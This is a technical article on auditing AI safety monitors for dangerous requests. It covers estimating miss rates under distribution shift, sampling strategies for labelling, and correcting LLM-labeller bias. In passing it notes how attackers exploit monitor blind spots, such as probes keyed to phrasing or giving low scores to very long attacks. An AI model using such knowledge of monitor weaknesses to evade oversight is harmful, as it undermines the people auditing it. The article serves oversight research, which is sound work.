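*Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) proves that the maximum-likelihood estimate is robust to requests from neither class. The error they add depends on their share of traffic, not on what they look like. But even a small share is too much for most monitors. If 1% of requests were of a new kind and all of them raised an alarm, matrix inversion would estimate the base rate at 2.5% instead of 0.1%.

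Label shift is also a strong assumption, because "dangerous" and "harmless" each cover many kinds of request, and the mix can change. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example with three classes, in which class A keeps its share of the data while B becomes rarer and C more common. The classifier sometimes mistakes C for A but never mistakes B for A, so its false-alarm rate for A rises from 12.5% to 18.75%, although nothing changes within any class. A miss rate can rise in the same way. If a probe misses 5% of one kind of attack and 50% of another, its overall miss rate rises from 9.5% to 27.5% when the second kind grows from a tenth of attacks to half.

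### Average confidence and confidence cutoffs

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own prediction. If the classifier were calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy. Temperature scaling, the usual correction for an overconfident network, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant chosen on labelled source data, but that constant may be wrong after a shift. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, argue that average confidence tends to overestimate performance because detectors become overconfident on unfamiliar data. They propose comparing the detector's outputs with the class frequencies in its training data. If a safety monitor were assessed this way, a change in the base rate alone would look like a loss of performance.

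Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), needs only the ranking of confidences:

1. On labelled source examples, find the cutoff t for which the share of examples with confidence below t equals the error rate.
2. On unlabelled target requests, report the share with confidence below t as the estimated error.

ATC's estimate is correct after the shift if the share of examples below the cutoff still equals the share that the classifier gets wrong, even if they aren't the same examples. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that the shares stay equal in a simple model with one reliable feature and one spurious feature that correlates with the label without determining it, provided that only the strength of that correlation changes. If the range of the reliable feature shrinks in the target data, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

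### Disagreement between classifiers

The service could also train a second monitor and count how often the two disagree. Let e₁ and e₂ be their overall errors on the target, b the share of requests that both get wrong, and D the share on which they disagree. With two classes, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so

D = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

D therefore equals the first monitor's error if exactly half of the second monitor's errors are on inputs the first also gets wrong. If the share is larger, D underestimates the first monitor's error. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives an equivalent identity for ensembles and gives an example in which a badly calibrated second model still yields the exact accuracy.

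*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the finding that, on source data, two training runs of one network with different random starts or data orderings agree about as often as they are correct. This match may not hold after a shift. Zang and colleagues warn that detectors with the same training data and architecture may then make the same errors. If two probes both miss a new kind of attack, they agree on it, so comparing their outputs does not reveal the error.

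Disagreement does give a lower bound on error that holds under any shift. Since b can't be negative, at least one of the two monitors has an error of D/2 or more. It also gives an upper bound, e₁ ≤ e₂ + D, but using it requires knowing the second monitor's error on the target. Both bounds apply to overall error, which combines misses and false alarms. If two monitors disagree on 2% of requests, at least one of them is wrong on 1% or more, but at a base rate of 0.1% nearly all of those errors must be false alarms.

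### Accuracy and agreement on the line

When researchers test many models on a source distribution and a shifted target distribution, they often find that target accuracy is nearly a linear function of source accuracy. For classifiers, the relation is usually closest to linear after applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal CDF, to both accuracies. If this "accuracy on the line" pattern held for safety monitors, a service that knew the line could estimate a monitor's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

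LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, explain when such a relation should exist for linear classifiers. They consider classifiers trained with a ridge penalty, in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow together. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and a fixed vector of true weights determines the correct label. Only the covariance of the inputs differs between source and target. In this limit, the trained weights are a multiple of the true weights plus random noise, restricted to the directions in which the training inputs vary. The error on both distributions then depends only on the ratio of noise to signal. Two classifiers with the same source error R_S also have the same target error R_T, whatever their training loss, ridge penalty or number of examples:

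tan²(πR_T) = (κμ/γ) tan²(πR_S) + μ − 1

Here π is the number 3.14…, not the base rate. The ratio κ/γ is above 1 if the target puts more weight on features that training captured poorly. With μ = 1 and κ/γ = 4, source errors of 5% and 10% become target errors of 9.8% and 18.3%. The constant μ exceeds 1 if labels in the target depend on directions that never varied in training. In one of LeJeune and colleagues' simulations, an eighth of the target's directions were new, so μ was 8/7. Even a classifier with no errors on the source would then have an error of 11.5% on the target. Unlabelled traffic can reveal the new directions, but not how the labels depend on them.

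LeJeune and colleagues also trained seven image networks to tell odd digits from even ones and tested them on a harder set of digits. A fitted curve described six of the seven networks well. But the relation fails if performance is measured by logistic loss instead of error rate, and with some penalties other than ridge, it holds only for shifts with κ = γ. The model also treats the two classes as equally common and symmetric, so the miss rate always equals the false-alarm rate, and the model can't predict the miss rate at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms.

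*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when neural networks' source and target accuracies fall on a line, the source and target agreements between pairs of networks also fall on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore estimate target accuracy without target labels by measuring how often each pair of networks agrees on source and target inputs, fitting a line to those agreements, and applying it to each network's source accuracy. If the agreements don't form a line, the developer shouldn't use the method. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal, and it notes that the matching slope and intercept are specific to neural networks, so a service shouldn't expect them for linear probes. If only 0.1% of requests are dangerous, those requests can change the agreement between two monitors by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the line would describe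 how the monitors treat harmless traffic.

Accuracy on the line also has known exceptions. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) identifies two data sets where the pattern fails, Camelyon-WILDS and SearchQA. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) found a clear line for some pairs of data sets, almost no correlation for others, and some pairs where every model did badly on the target. It found no cases where higher source accuracy systematically meant lower target accuracy, but *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) did.

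Later work suggests that the choice of test data explains much of this conflict. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular benchmarks lack the shifts that would lower the accuracy of a model that relies on spurious features. Combining many kinds of target example can also hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that widely used benchmarks contain coherent groups of target examples on which target accuracy does not rise with source accuracy. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the search for these groups used thousands of models and looked for examples that the models most accurate on source data got wrong, while separating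 out those that were simply hard to classify.

The line can even slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong training labels and many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this. A classifier can fit the wrong labels by relying on irrelevant features, which causes errors once those features shift. Agreement does not protect against such failures. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), spurious correlations bent the line into a moon shape, and agreement formed a separate moon above it, so it would have overestimated target accuracy.

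Attackers keep using whatever gets past the monitor, so they have a reason to produce these shifts. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested relied on phrasing, the kind of spurious feature that breaks the line.

### Estimated accuracy and the miss rate

Published tests mostly measure how well these methods predict accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues compared several of them on image networks and on small language models that classify text. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true target accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on source data. The importance weights use only the classifier's confidence.

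| Source and shift | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 10.8 | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Photographs of objects, new subtypes | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 20.1 |

ATC is the most accurate method in every row. The toxic comments are the closest to a safety monitor's task, and ATC's estimate is still off by 7.1 points there. If 0.1% of requests are dangerous, missing all of them lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points, which is far too little for any of these methods to detect. Every method fails badly on the last row, which resembles a new kind of attack.

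Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested estimates of the detection rate, which is one minus the miss rate. Their three image tasks include 197 shifts, some of them synthetic corruptions and some changes of hospital. Two tasks used training sets in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The networks were typically overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so Li and colleagues adjusted the confidence separately for each predicted class. Averaged over four estimation methods, the adjustment changed the gaps as follows:

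| Quantity estimated | Gap with one adjustment for all classes | Gap with an adjustment per class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Detection rate | 20.4 points | 15.0 points |
| Precision | 31.2 points | 27.0 points |

Adjusting each class separately helps, but an estimated detection rate that is typically wrong by 15 points is of little use for certifying a monitor. The test may also overstate how well the methods work. For the two tasks with artificially rare classes, Li and colleagues left the validation set unchanged, so they had plenty of labelled examples of those classes for the adjustment, which a service with 30 dangerous examples would not have.

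The Gaussian probe shows how the methods can all fail at once. In the earlier example, both class means fell by 0.5, the classes stayed equally common, and the miss rate rose from 6.7% to 15.9%. The table gives each method's estimate with unlimited source labels and unlimited unlabelled traffic. ATC's estimated misses are the requests that raise no alarm and fall below the confidence cutoff.

| Method | What it assumes stays the same | Average error | Miss rate |
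|---|---|---|---|
| Label-shift correction | Scores within each class | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Importance weighting on the score | Chance of danger at each score | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| ATC | Link between the cutoff and the errors | 7.6% | 8.3% |
| True value after the shift | | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Average confidence, calibrated on June's labels, gives the same result as importance weighting on the score. All the estimates of average error are within 2.4 percentage points of the truth, which would look acceptable in a published comparison. But the estimated miss rates are at most about half the true rate. They are also close to one another, so a developer who ran all the methods as a cross-check would be falsely reassured. A hundred labelled dangerous requests from July, about 16 of them missed, would usually be enough to show that every miss-rate estimate in the table is too low.

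## How many new labels does an error estimate need after deployment?

The service can measure the probe's error in July by labelling a random sample of July's requests. The number of errors in the sample is again binomial, so the exact bounds used before deployment still hold, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The service needs no data from June.

The number of labels needed depends on how rare errors are. If a small share p of requests are errors, the estimate of p from n labels has a 95% margin of about 1.96/√(np), as a fraction of p. The relative precision therefore depends only on np, the expected number of errors in the sample. A margin of half the true rate takes about 15 errors, and a margin of a tenth takes about 384.

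### An invented audit

Suppose the service received one million requests in July, and 1,000 of them were dangerous. The probe flagged 10,000 requests, including 800 of the dangerous ones, so its miss rate was 20%. The service knows how many requests are in each group below, but not how many of them are dangerous.

| Group | Requests | Dangerous | Requests per dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 800 | 12.5 |
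| Unflagged, highest scores | 9,900 | 150 | 66 |
| Unflagged, all lower scores | 980,100 | 50 | 19,602 |

About one in 5,000 unflagged requests is a miss, so estimating the total of 200 misses to within 50% would require labeling about 76,000 of these requests at random.

Labeling flagged requests finds dangerous ones with far fewer labels, but it doesn't limit how many the filter could have missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter that selects items for review. The labels on flagged requests would be the same even if every unflagged request were dangerous, so a valid upper bound on misses that uses only those labels can't be lower than the total number of unflagged requests.

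### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the requests into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Let w_j be stratum j's share of the requests, ε_j its error rate and n_j the number of labels it receives. If ē_j is the error rate observed in stratum j, the estimate is Σ w_j ē_j, and its variance is

Σ w_j² ε_j(1 − ε_j) / n_j

The estimate is unbiased as long as every stratum receives some labels. Its variance depends on how the service divides the labels and is lowest under Neyman allocation, which makes n_j proportional to w_j√(ε_j(1 − ε_j)). The table uses this formula to divide 1,000 labels between the two unflagged groups.

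| Division of the labels | High scores | Lower scores | Standard deviation of the estimated number of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 10 | 990 | 442 |
| Even | 500 | 500 | 318 |
| Neyman allocation | 147 | 853 | 260 |

Plain random sampling has a standard deviation of 445, so stratifying in proportion to size gains almost nothing. Neyman allocation gives the same precision as random sampling with about a third of the labels. But even its standard deviation of 260 is larger than the 200 misses the service wants to count, so 1,000 labels are too few however the service divides them. With Neyman allocation, it takes about 26,000 labels to get a margin of error of half the true number of misses.

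Neyman allocation puts 85% of the labels in the lower-scoring group, where misses are rarest. If the labels are split evenly instead, that group contributes 97% of the estimate's variance, although it contains only a quarter of the misses. With 500 labels in that group, each miss found adds 1,960 to the estimated number of misses. Adding labels to the high-scoring group finds more misses but hardly improves the estimate.

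### Importance sampling by score

The service can also let each request's chance of selection rise smoothly with its score. Let q_i be the chance of choosing request i on a given draw, N the number of requests and z_i equal to 1 if request i is an error and 0 otherwise. The importance-sampling estimate averages z_i/(N q_i) over the n draws, and its variance is

(1/n) [ Σ z_i/(N² q_i) − ε² ]

where ε is the true error rate. The estimate is unbiased if q_i is positive for every request that could be an error. The service doesn't know which requests those are, so every request needs a positive chance. A very small chance is enough to avoid bias, but it can make the variance huge. An error with a hundredth of its chance under random sampling adds a hundred times as much to the variance.

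Pinterest uses a version of this method to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which draws a new sample every day. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

views × (score^γ + floor)

where the score comes from a safety classifier, and the small positive floor keeps every item eligible. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the score made violations between 6 and 11.4 times as common in the samples for three policies.

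A stronger preference for high scores (a larger γ) can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by about another 15%. At γ = 4, however, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

They also simulated a classifier that gradually loses its ability to recognise violations. The estimate remained unbiased, and its interval widened by 63% in the worst case. A new kind of attack that always scores close to the floor is a harder problem, because most samples would contain no example of it and the interval would stay narrow.

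### Combining the two methods

Stratified importance sampling divides the requests into strata and uses the score to choose requests within each one. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this combination at Amazon on six data sets, always dividing the labels among strata in proportion to their size. The table gives each method's efficiency, the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method. A method with an efficiency of 2 needs about half as many labels as random sampling. A dash means the comparison didn't include the method.

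| Data set | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digit images) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
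| Pen-written digits | 3.78% | 40 | – | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Pen-written digits | 3.78% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Amazon's proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Amazon's proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The combination always beat random sampling, by factors of about 1.4 to 9. The gain was largest on two data sets with very low error rates, where random sampling finds few errors. Plain importance sampling scored higher than the combination in three rows, but only the difference on pen-written digits looks real. The differences on CIFAR-10 and the proprietary data are well within the simulation error. These results come from configurations selected from a larger set, and a service with one labelling budget can't try several and keep the best.

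Marsigli and Lopez de Haro claim that the combination beats importance sampling under mild conditions, but their proof contains an error. It treats importance sampling as if it drew from each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size. If a share r_j of its draws actually falls in stratum j, the variance of importance sampling minus that of the combination is

(1/n) [ Σ w_j (w_j/r_j − 1) A_j + Σ w_j (ε_j − ε)² ]

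where A_j is the mean squared value of the weighted errors within stratum j. The second sum favours the combination. The first is negative when importance sampling makes extra draws in strata with many errors, which is usually the reason for using it.

In the invented audit, importance sampling takes half its draws from the high-scoring group and half from the lower-scoring group, with equal chances within each. The standard deviation of its estimate is 318. Stratified sampling that labels each group in proportion to its size has a standard deviation of 442. A service with rare misses should therefore give high-scoring strata more than their proportional share of labels.

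### Active testing

The methods so far can fix every request's chance of selection before labelling starts. Active testing usually chooses requests one at a time, using earlier labels to decide which to label next. *Active Testing* (2021) notes that this biases a simple average of the errors, and that the bias does far more harm in testing than in training. Its estimator weights the errors to correct this bias. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes the usual setting, in which the classifier stays fixed, the unlabelled cases are already available and labelling is the main cost.

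Active testing often relies on a surrogate, a second model that predicts where the model being tested is likely to be wrong. For a large language model, building and updating a surrogate can cost more than the labels it saves. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that a smaller language model works as a surrogate if its prompt contains a few labelled examples, and that it doesn't need updating during the test. They also give a way to estimate active testing's error from a single run. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) avoids training a surrogate. With 70 labels per benchmark, its estimates were close to those of an ideal Neyman allocation.

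Learning from earlier labels doesn't always help. On MNIST, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that an adaptive form of importance sampling had an efficiency of 10.3 with 100 labels and 12.8 with 1,400, compared with 9.0 and 9.3 for their own method. On the breast cancer data with 50 labels, its efficiency was only 1.2, compared with 1.65 for their method. An adaptive method can't learn where errors occur until it has found some. In the invented audit, the first 500 random labels on unflagged requests would have a 90% chance of containing no misses.

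### What an audit with no low-scoring misses proves

Suppose the service labels all 10,000 flagged requests and 500 requests from each of the two unflagged groups. On average, it will find seven or eight misses among the 500 from the high-scoring group. It has a 97% chance of finding none among the 500 from the lower-scoring group, because that group has only one miss per 19,602 requests.

With seven misses, the service would estimate 7/500 × 9,900 = 139 misses, with a 95% interval of 37 to 241 under the usual normal approximation. The probe would appear to catch 85% of dangerous requests, close to the true 80%. But if the lower scores contained 1,000 misses instead of 50, the audit would still find none of them 60% of the time, and the service would then report the same interval even though the true total was 1,150. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns about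 the same problem in document search, where a small sample of the documents a search left out may contain nothing relevant, making the search seem to have found everything.

The exact bound is much less reassuring. At 95% confidence, no misses in 500 labels means a miss rate below 0.6% in the low-scoring group, which still allows about 5,900 misses among 980,100 requests. Even if the service knew that the high-scoring group had exactly 150 misses, it could guarantee only that the probe caught 800 of at most 6,800 dangerous requests, or about 12%. More labels on the lower scores improve the guarantee slowly:

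| Low-scoring requests labelled, with no misses | Misses still possible there | Guaranteed share caught | Chance of finding no misses if there are 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,900 | 12% | 97% |
| 5,000 | 590 | 52% | 77% |
| 20,000 | 150 | 73% | 36% |

This weakness can be easy to overlook when the bound on misses is expressed as a share of all traffic. Here, 5,900 misses are only 0.6% of July's requests, but almost six times the true number of dangerous requests. In a similar example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of items are relevant, and an audit shows that the relevant items the filter missed make up at most 0.5% of all items. The filter may still have missed half of the relevant items.

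They also prove that no audit can do much better in the worst case. To show that there are fewer than m misses among N₀ unflagged requests, any valid audit needs on the order of N₀/m labels on unflagged requests, even if there are no misses. This holds for audits that use earlier labels to choose what to label next and for audits that also label every flagged request. A random sample with no misses needs about 3N₀/m labels at 95% confidence, which is within a constant factor of this limit. With such a sample, ruling out 200 or more misses among the 990,000 unflagged requests takes about 15,000 labels.

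Scores can therefore make an estimate more precise, but a guarantee still needs a large sample of low-scoring requests. A shift is also likely to produce new misses among these requests. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe gave low scores to nearly all very long attacks, so an audit that mainly sampled high-scoring requests would rarely find those attacks.

The service should keep some of its labels for random sampling and also define strata that don't depend on the probe, such as request length, language or the type of tool in use. Very long requests are a small part of most traffic, so labeling a few hundred of them could reveal a failure that random sampling would miss, but only if someone thinks to define that stratum.

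### Guarantees for several classes

An operator may want a separate guarantee for each of K classes of request, such as cyberattacks, weapons and fraud. Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction shows that ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²) labels per class are enough to estimate all K error rates to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, this is 738 labels for one class, or 1,199 per class for ten classes.

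*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* finds the same growth for a related problem and proves that it is unavoidable in the worst case. The classifier can return several labels for one input, including each label whose score passes that label's threshold. Each class needs a threshold that includes the correct label for, for example, 90% of its members. Setting all K thresholds to within ε takes on the order of K log K/ε² labelled target examples in total, with the factor log K arising because every threshold must be right at once.

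The lower bound applies when the audit fixes the number of labels per class in advance and the shift can take any form. The paper leaves open whether adaptive labelling could require fewer labels. Fewer may also be enough if the service can justify assuming a particular kind of shift, such as label shift.

For a monitor with two classes, the service could raise an alarm whenever the predicted set of labels includes "dangerous". To keep the miss rate and the false-alarm rate below 5% at 95% confidence, the paper's method needs at least 86 examples of each class. With fewer, it sets the thresholds to infinity and flags every request. If the service draws requests at random and 0.1% are dangerous, the paper's formula for mixed traffic requires about 200,000 labels.

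A finite threshold can also be too cautious to be useful. In an experiment with 60 human actions, the method needed 74 labeled examples per class before it produced a finite threshold for every class. With 79 examples per class, it returned 4.4 times as many labels per input as ordinary thresholds, which lack the high-confidence guarantee, and with 149 it still returned 2.25 times as many.

### Failures too rare to sample

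A related problem is estimating how often a language model itself fails after safety fine-tuning. If the model writes insecure code once in 100,000 attempts, measuring that rate directly can take hundreds of thousands of attempts. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make the failure common, measure its rate under those conditions, and extrapolate back to the original rate.

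Their method needs the model before fine-tuning, M, and after it, N. At each token it combines their probabilities:

log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) + constant

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model and α = 0 the original one. Positive values push the model further in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning. The method has three steps:

1. Amplify: generate text at several positive values of α.
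2. Locate: measure how far each α changes the model's output, which needs no labels, and use this to choose an α* where failures are common but their rate hasn't begun to level off.
3. Estimate: label about 1,000 outputs at α*, and use the failures to calculate both their rate P* and its slope s on a logarithmic scale.

The slope s is the average, over these failures, of how fast the log-probability of the output rises with α. The estimated failure rate at another value β is

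P(β) = P* exp((β − α*)s)

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with large direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three of the count. They tested versions of one 8-billion-parameter model on writing short pieces of code, and the failure rates were as low as a few in 100,000. The labelled outputs can also give an importance-sampling estimate, which weights each failure by the ratio of its probability under the target model to its probability at α*.

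How well each estimate works depends on coverage, which is the share of the target model's failures whose exact program also appears among the amplified failures. The table gives the ratio of each estimate to the direct count for six of the twelve harder targets, where the model wrote whole function bodies.

| Coverage | Failure rate, direct count | Extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
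| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 61% | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

At low coverage, importance sampling gave estimates up to about 75 times too low, because it can't give weight to failures that never occurred in the sample. Low-scoring misses cause the same problem in an audit of traffic. The extrapolation was closer in the first four rows, but still about eight times too low in the third. It assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly from α* back to the target, which labels at α* alone can't confirm. At high coverage, importance sampling was usually more accurate than the extrapolation. An auditor can't use coverage to choose between the two, because measuring it requires the direct count that the method is meant to avoid.

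A service could define a failure as a harmful output that its monitor doesn't flag, and use the method to estimate how often that happens on a given prompt. Reichherzer and colleagues didn't test this use, and their experiments covered only fixed prompts. Their low-coverage results depend on what the benchmark counts as a failure. In the second and third rows, every failure in the direct count came from a program that loaded the file safely but didn't handle the resulting error. The security test rejected these programs even though they didn't show the unsafe behaviour it was meant to detect.

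## Can another model supply the labels?

The July audit needed many human labels because misses were rare. A language model could label all one million requests at a small fraction of the cost. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of dangerous requests and mislabels one in every 1,000 harmless requests as dangerous.

| Group | Requests | Dangerous | Model's count of dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the probe | 10,000 | 800 | 729 |
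| Unflagged | 990,000 | 200 | 1,170 |

The probe's true miss rate is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Estimated from the model's labels, it is 1,170 in 1,899, or 62%. With so many labels, the usual 95% interval is narrow, from 59% to 64%, but it is far above the true rate. Most of the error comes from the 990 harmless unflagged requests that the model labeled dangerous.

Let θ be the true share of dangerous requests, r the labeller's recall and f its false-positive rate. The labeller calls a share r of the dangerous requests dangerous, and a share f of the harmless ones, so the measured share is

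θ_L = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the true share of positives (θ) is 0.1%, and the labeling model flags 90% of positives (r) and 0.1% of negatives (f). The measured share is then 0.19%, and about half of the measured positives are false. Adding more model labels narrows the interval around 0.19% rather than the true 0.1%.

When danger is this rare, the false positive rate f matters far more than the recall r. Perfect recall would raise the measured share by only 0.01 percentage points, while removing the false positives would lower it by 0.1 points. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their labelling prompts at Pinterest for a low f and only require recall to stay above a limit. The bias reverses when danger is more common. In this example, the model undercounts once θ exceeds f/(1 − r + f), about 1%.

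### Correcting for known label errors

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (θ_L − f) / (r − f)

This is the earlier base-rate formula for label shift, with the labeller in place of the monitor. With the true r and f, it turns 0.19% back into 0.1%. In practice, the service has to estimate r and f from requests that people have also labelled, and the uncertainty in both passes into the result:

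variance ≈ [Var(θ_L) + θ² Var(r) + (1 − θ)² Var(f)] / (r − f)²

For rare dangers, the Var(f) term dominates. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless requests and find that the model wrongly labeled ten of them dangerous. The corrected share has a margin of error of about ±0.07 percentage points when the true share is 0.1%. Additional model labels don't narrow this margin, because they reduce only Var(θ_L). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide human labels between positive and negative cases that shortens the interval. For a rare danger, most human labels should go to harmless cases.

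Small checks leave f very uncertain. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the labelling model recognised 61 of 70 positive cases and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 negative ones, which puts f at an estimated 3.2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.7% to 9%. If the model then labelled 5% of a large batch positive, the true share could be anything from zero to about 5%. The paper includes this uncertainty in its intervals by redrawing r and f 10,000 times, and it sets the corrected share to zero whenever the measured share is below f.

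If the labelling model finds no positives, the formula has nothing to correct. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model with a recall of about 20% reported no failures in one batch of conversations from a company's transaction agents. The paper concludes that a near-zero count is uninformative about the true rate. That conclusion is slightly too strong if the recall is known. If a model flags none of 1,000 independent items, the share it would flag overall is below 0.3% at 95% confidence, so a recall of 20% would put the true share below 1.5%. But the paper measured recall over types of failure, not individual turns, so its 20% can't be used in this calculation.

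The correction saves the most human work if the service measures r and f once and reuses them every month. However, a shift can change the labeller's errors as well as the monitor's. If f rises to 0.2% and the service still uses 0.1%, the corrected share is 0.21%, twice the true value. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the resulting error grows in proportion to 1/(r − f). In one of Fiedler's tests, a model judged two other models' answers to biology questions. Its r − f was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Using one model's r and f to correct both models' scores gave a confident ranking that put the worse model first.

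### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need r or f. The service averages the model's labels over all N requests, has people label a small random sample of n, and adds the average difference between human and model labels in that sample:

estimate = average of Ŷ over N + average of (Y − Ŷ) over n

Here Y is the human label and Ŷ the model's. If the model overcounts, the second term is negative on average by exactly that amount, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. When the two sets of requests are separate, the variance is

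Var(Ŷ)/N + Var(Y − Ŷ)/n

The method works for any yes-or-no quantity, including whether the probe was wrong about a request. Suppose the probe is wrong on 5% of requests, and the model disagrees with people about whether it was wrong on 2%, equally often in each direction. The difference Y − Ŷ is then 1 for 1% of requests, −1 for another 1% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.02. The variance of Y is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With unlimited model labels, the service therefore needs about 2.4 times fewer human labels (0.0475/0.02). Measuring the error rate to within one percentage point takes 768 human labels instead of 1,825.

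A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance:

estimate = average of Y over n + λ × (average of Ŷ over N − average of Ŷ over n)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPI always has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. The table applies the paper's formulas to two cases with unlimited model labels and a random sample of human-labelled examples. In the second case, the labeller again has 90% recall and an f of 0.1%.

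| Method | Human labels for a 5% error rate, ±1 point | Human labels for a 0.1% share, ±0.05 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1,825 | 15,400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1,103 | 20,700 |
| PPI | 768 | 16,900 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 687 | 8,800 |

When danger is rare, both the Rogan–Gladen estimator and plain PPI need more human labels than the service would need without the model. Only PPI++ saves labels, and it saves fewer if the service has to estimate λ.

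For a monitor's overall error, the gain from plain PPI is roughly the probe's error rate divided by the labeller's, here 5% divided by 2%. This is because, with two classes, the labeller is wrong about whether the probe erred exactly when it is wrong about the request. The gain vanishes once the labeller is wrong about as often as the probe, so PPI needs a more accurate labeller to help with a more accurate monitor.

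The gain from PPI++ depends on R², the squared correlation between human and model labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that R² is the share of human labels saved, so an R² of 0.5 halves the number needed. The gain also grows with the number of model labels. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives an example with an R² of 0.60, in which 1,000 human answers are worth about 2,174 when the model predicts 10,000 more, and about 2,463 when it predicts 100,000.

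In *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) extend the method to detection rates, false-alarm rates and AUROC. In large samples, their estimates are never less precise than those from human labels alone. They also derive versions for covariate shift between the human-labelled requests and the rest, so a service could reuse human labels from June if the change since then is covariate shift.

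### Small samples and rare events

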